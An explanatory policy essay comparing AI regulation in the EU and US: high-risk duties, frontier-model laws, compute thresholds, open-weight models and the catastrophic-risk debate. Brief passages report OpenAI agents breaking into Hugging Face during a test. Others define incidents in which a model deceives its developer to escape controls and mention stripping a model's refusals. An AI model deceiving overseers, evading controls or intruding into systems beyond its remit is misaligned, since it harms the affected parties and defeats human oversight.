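Colorado's new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). This is a loss because an explanation can help one applicant correct a mistake, but it can't show that a tool rejects too many women. Amsterdam found that sort of bias in its welfare model only because it tested the model on everyone.

### The EU's high-risk duties

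The EU's rules for high-risk systems require much more work before anyone uses the system. The provider, usually the company that develops it, has to manage risks, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation and design the system so that a person can oversee it. It must also test accuracy and security, register the system in an EU database and report serious incidents once it is in use. For credit and hiring systems, the provider certifies its own compliance and doesn't need an outside audit.

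A bank that buys a scorecard also has duties as its deployer. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs and tell applicants it uses the system. Lenders and public bodies must also assess the system's effect on people's rights before they first use it. A borrower who gets a harmful decision can demand an explanation of the system's role. National authorities enforce these duties, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

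These duties don't apply yet. Those for hiring, credit and the other uses in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved them to 2 December 2027. It also set 2 August 2028 as the start date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

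The exemption for existing systems may matter more than the delay. If a private bank's scorecard is already in use on 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties don't apply to it until its design changes significantly. A supplier that has lawfully sold one copy by then can keep selling the unchanged product to new customers. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but private ones have no final date. Companies therefore have a reason to launch early and avoid improvements. Lawyers will probably argue about whether refitting a scorecard on new loans counts as a significant change.

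The European Parliament and Council also now let providers and deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when they strictly need it to detect or correct bias and other data won't do. They must protect the data and delete it afterwards. The amendment doesn't require anyone to check for bias in systems outside the high-risk category.

Until December 2027, European borrowers rely mostly on data protection law, which applies whether or not a scorecard counts as AI. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. In February 2025 it ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how such a decision used their data. European borrowers can therefore already ask some of the same questions as American ones.

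### Frontier developers in the EU

Any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU has four basic duties, set out in the European Commission's *Article 53*. It must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026.

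Developers of models with systemic risk have further duties, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* summarises. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the compute threshold. They must also test the model (including with deliberate attacks), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from theft or misuse.

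A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. For example, a developer that signs it must make an initial report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. Developers can use the code to demonstrate compliance, but the European Parliament and Council stress that the code doesn't create a legal presumption of conformity. A developer that refuses to sign must show another adequate way of complying. Meta refused, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

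Which authority supervises an AI product depends on who built the product and who built the underlying model. The Commission's AI Office supervises most systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If a bank builds a loan adviser on someone else's model, national authorities supervise the adviser and the AI Office supervises the model, so the bank may need answers from both.

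### Three American states

California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model and a large frontier developer in nearly identical ways. Each state's law applies to any developer whose models are accessible to users there, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, and that includes practically every major developer in the world. The article reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, and that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

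California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The later laws are the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
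| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

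In all three states, a large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. It must also publish a report with each new model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. Only the attorney general can seek the civil penalties. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, a first violation would cost at most $1 million, whereas the EU's maximum fine of 3% of revenue would be $600 million.

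Of the three laws, only Illinois's requires an outside audit, but the auditor mainly examines whether the developer has complied with the law and its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. None of the three laws lets officials block a release because they think the model is too dangerous.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers deaths or injuries from stolen weights or a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

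OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without killing or injuring anyone, and nothing suggests that the damage approached $1 billion. Whether OpenAI had to report the break-in would therefore depend on whether the agents had used "deceptive techniques" against the company, and whether a hacking test counts as a test designed to provoke such techniques. OpenAI could plausibly have argued that the most serious known failure of 2026 didn't qualify, and so the 72-hour deadline didn't apply.

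New York and Illinois handle marginal risk sensibly. Both exclude the risk from information that people can already find in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore use a textbook as the baseline, but not a recent open-weight model.

### Where the open-source exemption ends

EU law exempts developers of free and open-source models from some requirements. They don't have to keep technical documentation for regulators or write guidance for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.

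The reduced obligations do not apply if the model has systemic risk or if the developer makes money from access to it. PPC Land gives the example of a dual licence that charges commercial users. Kimi K3 probably does not qualify, regardless of how much computation was used to train it, because its licence has a separate agreement for large companies that sell access.

The American state laws have no open-source exemption. New York and Illinois define deploying a model to include making it available for others to copy or modify, which covers releasing its weights. But the laws also have the 10^26 threshold, and Kimi K3.1 Pro may well fall below it, in which case Moonshot would have no obligations under New York's law. A company that hosted Kimi there wouldn't either, because businesses that only use, host or build on other people's models aren't frontier developers, according to Davis Wright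 Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

### Duties after modifying a model

Fine-tuning somebody else's model rarely makes a company responsible for it. Under the Commission's guidelines, the company becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation. For the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, that would be:

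7.2 × 10^23 / 3 = 2.4 × 10^23 operations

If nobody knows the original figure, the guidelines use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. Even a company above this cutoff only has to document its own changes.

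The rule spares thousands of small developers from pointless paperwork, but it also misses the most worrying modification. Suppose someone strips a small model's refusals in ten hours on the kind of chip that trained Stable Diffusion:

10 × 3,600 × (312 × 10^12) × 0.3 ≈ 3.4 × 10^18 operations

That is about 70,000 times too little computation to make them a provider of the modified Llama. Computation is a poor measure of how much protection someone has removed from a model, though it is a reasonable measure of how much a developer has added.

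A system's purpose can still bring duties when the amount of computation doesn't. If a bank fine-tunes a small open-weight model to score borrowers, the bank becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must meet the full set of duties from December 2027. When a company turns another company's finished AI system into a high-risk one, the original supplier has to help with documentation, known failures and technical access. But the supplier can avoid this by clearly stating in advance that customers must not make that change, and most suppliers probably will.

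### Reviews and export controls

The US government's main scheme for checking frontier models is voluntary. President Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 under which companies can give officials access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release, according to *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026). The White House briefed companies on the details on 4 August. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that the scheme would exclude open models.

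Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relays unnamed sources quoted in the American press, reports that the White House's AI review covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, and that open-weight models might face review later if they make a large advance. The White House had still not published the terms in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders can't check them.

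If the reports are right, the exemption gets the timing backwards, because open-weight models are the ones that officials can't usefully review after release.

The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic covered only foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the company took both models offline for all users for more than two weeks. Export controls apply much less to public weights, because American export law generally doesn't cover published technology. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the largest closed models, but it exempted published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would scrap the rule.

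Some members of Congress have proposed going much further. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to prohibit importing AI technology from China or exporting it there. A ban on imports could deter large companies from using Chinese weights, but the government would struggle to find a copy on somebody's laptop. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in June 2025, is narrower and would keep Chinese models out of federal agencies. That would be easier to enforce, because the government can inspect its own computers.

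China also has export controls. In August 2020 it added several AI technologies, such as personalised recommendations based on data analysis, to its list of technologies that need an export licence. If officials applied such controls to model weights, they could delay the release of the next Kimi or GLM model.

### Which duties survive publication?

Duties to test a model, document it and report on its risks can work for open-weight models if developers have to meet them before release. The EU's systemic-risk duties continue after release, and the Commission can ask developers to withdraw or recall a model and fine those that refuse. But Moonshot could do little more than take down its own download page, and it would learn of incidents only if someone reported them.

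Duties to secure a model's weights largely end when the developer makes them public. New York and Illinois require large developers to explain how they protect "unreleased" weights, and the EU code's security measures stop applying to a model once its weights are public. This is logical, since there is no reason to guard weights against theft when anyone can download them. But it means that a developer can end its duty to guard a dangerous model by publishing its weights.

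Laws on use apply most consistently across the three kinds of system. A lender that runs an open-weight model such as Qwen on its own server has to explain a refusal, as it would with a closed model or a scorecard. These laws work because the lender has a known address, a licence it could lose and customers who can complain. They are much weaker against an anonymous criminal, whatever model the criminal uses.

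### The ban on sexual images

Since 2 December 2026, EU law has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The rule has no compute threshold and no exemption for open-source systems. A provider breaks it by offering a system intended for that purpose, or one that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards when such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible "without requiring significant technical modification". Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

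Grok's behaviour in January would be a clear case under these rules, because users needed only to type a request. Open-weight models are harder cases. The European Parliament and Council list filtered training data and refusal training among the possible safeguards, and a developer can apply both before release. When people get around the safeguards, the developer has to take whatever corrective measures are reasonable given how it released the system, and there may be few of these once the weights are published.

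The ban's reach could depend on two questions of wording. The ban applies to AI systems, so a developer that publishes only weights might argue that it has supplied a model, not a system. The reference to open-source releases suggests that lawmakers would reject that argument. The second question is whether installing a ready-made add-on file that reproduces one person's appearance counts as a significant technical modification. Installation takes a few clicks, so it probably shouldn't count, but a court may have to decide.

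The ban also doesn't cover many of the people who make these images. Organisations that use a system to make them break the law even if they bypassed its safeguards, but the AI Act doesn't impose duties on individuals who use AI for purely personal reasons. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home therefore falls under criminal law instead. In the United States, the Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish such images and, since May 2026, has required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The removal duty applies whichever model made the image, but only once the image is online.

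### Where the gaps are

The table compares four kinds of system. The open-weight column is for a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the small model is one like Stable Diffusion or the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1.

| Rule | Credit or hiring model | Closed frontier model | Open-weight model near the frontier | Small open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US credit law | Yes, for credit | If a lender uses it to decide | If a lender uses it to decide | If a lender uses it to decide |
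| US employment discrimination law | Yes, for hiring, but no duty to explain a rejection | If an employer uses it to screen people | If an employer uses it to screen people | If an employer uses it to screen people |
| New York City audit law | Hiring only; little enforcement | If it largely replaces human judgement in hiring | If it largely replaces human judgement in hiring | If it largely replaces human judgement in hiring |
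| Colorado SB 26-189, from January 2027 | If it materially influences the decision | If it materially influences such a decision | If it materially influences such a decision | If it materially influences such a decision |
| EU high-risk duties, from December 2027 | Yes, if it counts as AI; unchanged private systems already in use are exempt | Depends on the intended purpose | Depends on the intended purpose | Depends on the intended purpose |
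| EU general-purpose duties | No | Yes | Yes | Reduced if the licence is free and open-source; Stable Diffusion probably falls below the usual threshold |
| EU systemic-risk duties | No | Almost certainly | Probably, but a recall can't reach private copies | No, unless the Commission designates it |
| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | No | Very likely | Only above 10^26 operations | No |
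| White House review | No | Voluntary, for the strongest at hacking | No | No |
| US export controls on the model | No | The government used them in June 2026 | Generally not once the weights are public | Generally not once the weights are public |
| EU ban on sexual images | Not relevant | If it can make them and lacks safeguards | If it can make them and lacks safeguards; hard to correct after release | If it can make them and lacks safeguards; private users fall outside the ban |

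## Should rules target the model, the developer or the use?

Credit law regulates what a lender does with a score, a compute threshold applies to the model, and a revenue test applies to the company that built the model. Supporters of these approaches disagree mostly about frontier models, and none of them proposes regulating a bank's scorecard by the amount of computation used to build it.

### Rules on use

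Wang and colleagues argue that rules should target the use. Legislators designed audits, impact assessments and duties to explain when nearly all the systems they worried about did a single task. Wang and colleagues describe four ways general-purpose models differ from those systems, each of which makes these tools harder to apply.

Hiring, credit and tenant-screening systems all make decisions about people, so a legislator can write one set of rules on fairness and explanation for all of them. A general-purpose model that also writes children's stories and computer code has no such common purpose, so a rule covering everything it does can refer only to technical properties such as its size, which are poor indicators of any particular harm.

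General-purpose models are also harder to evaluate, a difficulty that laws often overlook. New Mexico bill HB 60 defined AI broadly enough to include chatbots, but required disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output. A lender could list those factors for a credit scorecard, but nobody could list them for a model trained on trillions of words.

Chatbots also raise legal questions about copyright, defamation and weapons control that credit scores mostly don't. Each of these fields has its own law and experts. Copyright lawyers apply tests of fair use, while weapons experts prefer to act before anyone has proved a harm, so a single AI statute may suit neither field.

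The last difference is how dispersed the supply chain is. The developer of a scorecard usually knows who will use it and why, but a general-purpose model may pass through several companies, and its original developer can't foresee most of the results. Courts rarely hold people liable for harm they couldn't foresee, which is why telephone makers aren't liable for crimes planned by phone.

Wang and colleagues recommend that regulators target applications and their consequences, use technical measures such as compute only as a last resort, and look beyond the AI system for other barriers that prevent harm.

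Their best argument for the first recommendation comes from farming. European law on genetically modified crops targeted one laboratory technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers switched to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations, and developed crops with similar commercial traits that the law didn't cover. These crops may have been no safer. A developer could similarly keep a model just below a compute threshold and make it more capable in some other way.

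The recommendation about other barriers is clearest in biology. Someone who wants to release a pathogen needs an idea, then genetic data, then a living organism, then a way to spread it. A law that controls dangerous materials still works if a chatbot only explains the biology, but it would work much less well if a chatbot found a recipe that used unrestricted materials.

Wang and colleagues would allow technical measures under three conditions:

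1. Rules on use are demonstrably impractical for the risk in question.
2. The risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology.
3. The benefits of the technical rule outweigh its harms.

A rule requiring image generators to filter out sexual images of real people could qualify, since such images spread faster than a court can act. A compute threshold aimed at biological weapons could also qualify, because punishment after a pandemic comes too late. A compute threshold for credit scoring would fail the first condition, since credit law already works without one.

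Rules on use, though, only work when there is a user. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face when nobody was using them for anything outside the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) add in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a customer is unlikely to detect a tendency to deceive that a model picked up in training.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also think that rules on use can be the most burdensome. HB 1709, which Texas legislators considered until March 2025, would have required impact assessments for AI that materially affected access to jobs or loans. They argue that an employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed one, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. This is a good objection to the bill, but better drafting would address much of it. For example, the federal test of whether an output is a "principal basis" for a decision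 would probably exclude the advertisement.

### Compute as a first filter

A government would want to know before a model's release whether it could help someone cause a disaster. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that training compute is the best available way to identify such models early. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. They also cost more to train, so a compute threshold mostly spares small companies.

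Outsiders can check it too, at least in principle. By Heim and Koessler's figures, one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Reaching the EU's threshold would take:

10^25 / (1.9 × 10^20) ≈ 53,000 chip-weeks

That is 5,000 chips for more than ten weeks, which a cloud company would almost certainly notice. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that governments rely on developers' self-reported figures, and that no government has an independent technical way to check them.

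Heim and Koessler would use a compute threshold only to select models for a closer look, not as a measure of danger. They would then base the developer's obligations on tests of the model's abilities. They also think most requirements in AI law shouldn't depend on compute at all.

Rules could instead select models by capability from the start. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as anything no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. That would include Kimi K3.1 Pro regardless of how much computation its training took. But nobody can run the benchmarks until the model exists. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that a law triggered by dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to look for them.

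The main objection to compute thresholds is that the link between compute and capability keeps changing. If the computation needed for a certain skill fell by two-thirds each year, a skill that takes 2 × 10^25 operations today would take about 7 × 10^24 next year, and a model that had it could fall below the EU's threshold.

Meanwhile, ordinary models are getting larger and passing the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months, and that the Commission hadn't committed to updating it. A fixed threshold can therefore cover too many models and still miss some dangerous ones. Heim and Koessler concede that it isn't obvious whether a threshold should move up or down.

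Regulators could tie the threshold to the largest model of the day. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that a rule for models at least a tenth as large as the largest would cover about 15 new models a year, and that this number would stay roughly stable. That would suit a regulator with a fixed budget. However, a model that can help someone make a weapon could fall below the threshold when a larger one comes out, and it would still be dangerous.

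Reasoning at run time is a harder problem. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, uses a rule of thumb in which each tenfold increase in the computation spent on answering is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training. For a model trained with 10^24 operations that gets 10,000 times the usual computation to answer:

24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8

The model would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 operations, which is well above California's threshold, even though it used only a tenth of the computation that triggers the EU's presumption.

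Ord notes that many methods stop improving long before they can use that much computation. Extra reasoning also helps most where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming. Unfortunately, this includes much of hacking, since an exploit either works or doesn't.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) proposes that thresholds count substantial fine-tuning, adjust for models built from other models, and account for computation at run time. But Ord points out that if a threshold included run-time computation, whether a model exceeded it would depend on how people use the model. The same weights could be below the threshold for a customer who wants a quick answer and above it for one who pays for a week of reasoning.

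*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) concludes that thresholds are still useful for a first screening but are not enough on their own. It rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict models while they run, and finds that commercial technology already exists for fifteen. None was adequate against a government determined to evade it, and they work less well on downloaded weights than on closed services.

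A threshold also requires staff to examine the models that cross it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission's model-evaluation unit had 36 people just before its new powers began in August. If thirty models crossed the threshold, the unit would have about one person for each.

Even a crude numerical threshold gives developers something to plan around, and the alternative may be no stated criterion at all. The White House's review of frontier models is officially voluntary, but *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the American advocacy group ARI, claims that the administration regularly prevents releases using criteria it hasn't specified.

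### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies that build the most advanced systems. They compare AI developers to banks, since a developer that changes its models every few weeks is more like a bank than a drug manufacturer. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a batch of pills rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory. With banks, regulators supervise the whole company because a failure elsewhere in the bank can make a financial product dangerous overnight.

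Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. This avoids some awkward questions about what counts towards a compute threshold, such as when a developer uses one model to write training text for another, or restarts a failed training run halfway through. They also mention o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. It beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming but was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A spending test would cover it because OpenAI made it.

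The larger advantage of rules that target the developer is that they can cover dangers that aren't properties of any model. A developer might let a spy steal a training method or fail to notice a saboteur on its staff. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, staff saw a warning and let the test continue. A law based only on the model's training computation or benchmark scores would not have covered that decision.

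Rules triggered by a model can cover some of this too. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the EU's duties may apply to models that a company never releases. The EU's voluntary code also has a commitment about the company itself. According to *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report by DG CNECT, the Commission's digital department, a developer must decide who oversees, owns and monitors systemic risks and who provides assurance that the process works, and must give those people enough money, staff and computing power. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law could combine a model-based trigger with duties on the company and call this a sensible intermediate step.

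If rules target the developer, lawmakers must still decide how strict to make them. ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* objects that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. A proposal in Lawfare, a legal publication, would create an industry body whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. A government agency would supervise the body, and developers could appeal to that agency and then to the courts. Such a body might have more technical expertise than a regulator, but its members would have an interest in lenient rules.

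A spending test also misses small developers, including the makers of most biological design tools. Companies might also split themselves up to stay below the threshold, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that courts and bank regulators have long experience with that tactic. They are less confident about how to handle dangerous models from developers behind the frontier, and admit that they "do not have any very good answer".

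### A foreign developer that publishes weights

An American law could define a company like Moonshot as a covered developer, but officials in Washington can't easily inspect its accounts or laboratories in China. If Moonshot spends less than $1 billion a year on research, the sample law also wouldn't cover it.

A government can still threaten a foreign company's sales. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the Commission's power to restrict access to a model and fine its provider. These powers should work against a company that earns money in Europe, but they work poorly against one that publishes a model file and has no European business, since the file remains available elsewhere. Koonin (2026) likewise writes in a Hoover Institution paper that governments can regulate applications of AI at home but have much more trouble verifying what developers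 do in other countries.

Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that banning the possession of dangerous models would threaten personal liberty, and doubt that a ban would work without close cooperation between governments. They would rather spend heavily on making infrastructure harder to attack. Ord offers the small consolation that if a model needs enormous computation to do something dangerous, anyone who downloads it has to pay for that computation.

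With foreign open-weight models, a government can regulate only the people and companies it can reach, such as hosting services and businesses that build products on the weights. Rules for these models therefore tend to become rules on use, whatever the legislator wanted to target.

### A lender replaces its scorecard

Suppose a lender replaces its logistic regression with a version of the smallest Llama 3.1 that it has fine-tuned on 200,000 old applications, including what applicants wrote about why they wanted the money. Each application is 2,000 tokens long, and training goes through the set three times:

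6 × (8 × 10^9) × (200,000 × 2,000 × 3) ≈ 5.8 × 10^19 operations

The lender's fine-tuning takes less than 0.01% of the compute used in the original training, which is small even for fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler put the usual figure at about 1%. The lender's job would have to be about 4,000 times larger to make the lender the provider of a new general-purpose model under the Commission's guidelines.

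Suppose the new model predicts defaults slightly better overall, but gives unfairly low scores to people who write imperfect English. The lender also can't work out the reasons for a score, as it could with the old formula. In the table, "compute threshold" means the EU's systemic-risk threshold, and "company rules" means Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law.

| | Rules on use | Compute threshold | Company rules |
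|---|---|---|---|
| Does the lender have duties? | Yes | No | No, unless it spends over $1 billion developing general-purpose AI |
| Does the base model's developer? | Rarely | Not for this model; probably for Kimi K3.1 Pro | Meta would; a foreign developer might be out of reach |
| Problems the rules could catch | Unfair refusals, missing reasons, poor accuracy | Dangerous skills in a large base model | Careless testing or security at a large developer |
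| Problems they would miss | Misuse of the same base model by criminals | The unfair refusals | The unfair refusals |
| Who answers to a refused applicant? | The lender | Nobody | Nobody |

Rules on use fit this case best, and they would still apply if the lender changed technology. In the EU, the change would also settle whether the lender's score counts as AI.

But the bias could have come from Llama itself. Wang and colleagues explain that under American product law, the supplier of a component is usually liable only if the component itself was defective or the supplier took a substantial part in building the final product. After fine-tuning, the component is hard to separate from the rest of the product. A court would have to determine whether the bias came from Meta's training or the lender's old loans, which would make the case slow and expensive.

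Wang and colleagues don't think this should excuse the original developers, who are few, powerful and able to control what they release. In practice, though, a lender that downloads a free model has nobody to share liability with. It might reasonably pay a supplier that will accept some liability by contract, or keep using its logistic regression model.

### Does catastrophic risk crowd out present harms?

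The choice of target affects which harms get attention. Rules on use mostly address harms that already happen, such as unfair refusals, while rules on frontier models and their developers largely address disasters that haven't happened. Some critics think these disasters get too much attention.

Before ChatGPT was released, the interview study *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had already reported a concern that stories about superintelligence "may distract from the pressing issues of the day". A 2023 *Nature* editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", called existential-risk stories "fearmongering". Hanna and Bender made a similar argument that year in *Scientific American*.

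On the other side, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement in May 2023 that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, rejects the idea of a trade-off and calls the claim of distraction untrue.

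That essay relies on *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines and opening passages about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated various risks.

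The headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In every group in the third experiment, people rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and rated the immediate harms as more likely.

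One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the many hypotheses tested, this difference just missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. The p-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so the result is consistent with a small drop but not with one as large as 0.42.

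The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about biased algorithms, but much weaker evidence about lawmakers. A survey participant can rate both risks highly without having to choose between them, whereas legislatures have limited time and agencies have limited budgets. The experiments also measured reactions straight after people read a few headlines, while critics worry about years of news coverage, lobbying and funding. The second experiment included questions about support for AI policies, but the main article doesn't report the answers. Gilardi drew a modest conclusion, telling the University of Zurich that the debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

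Campaigners may even do better by talking about present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose when the messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. Some of the researchers work for organisations that try to mobilise the public on AI, so they had a practical reason to find out which messages work.

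Lawmakers' actions fit both sides' accounts. The EU began enforcing its rules for the most advanced models on schedule in August 2026 but postponed those for hiring and credit, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports. A critic could say that concern about advanced models is distracting lawmakers from present harms. But the official reason for the delay was a lack of preparation, and the National Law Review notes that the amendment that postponed the rules also added the ban on sexual images, which is aimed at present harms.

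In the United States, concern about catastrophic risk and concern about algorithmic discrimination have sometimes declined together. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that President Trump called existential risk from AI a "hoax". His administration also told agencies to give low priority to discrimination cases based on disparate impact, so dismissing catastrophic risk evidently didn't free up effort to address algorithmic discrimination.

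These examples can't settle the question, because nobody knows what either government would have done with less talk of catastrophe. A better test would compare how legislators and agencies divided their hearings, staff and money before and after events that suddenly drew attention to extinction, such as the 2023 statement. If work on hiring and credit fell while work on frontier models rose, the critics would have a much stronger case.
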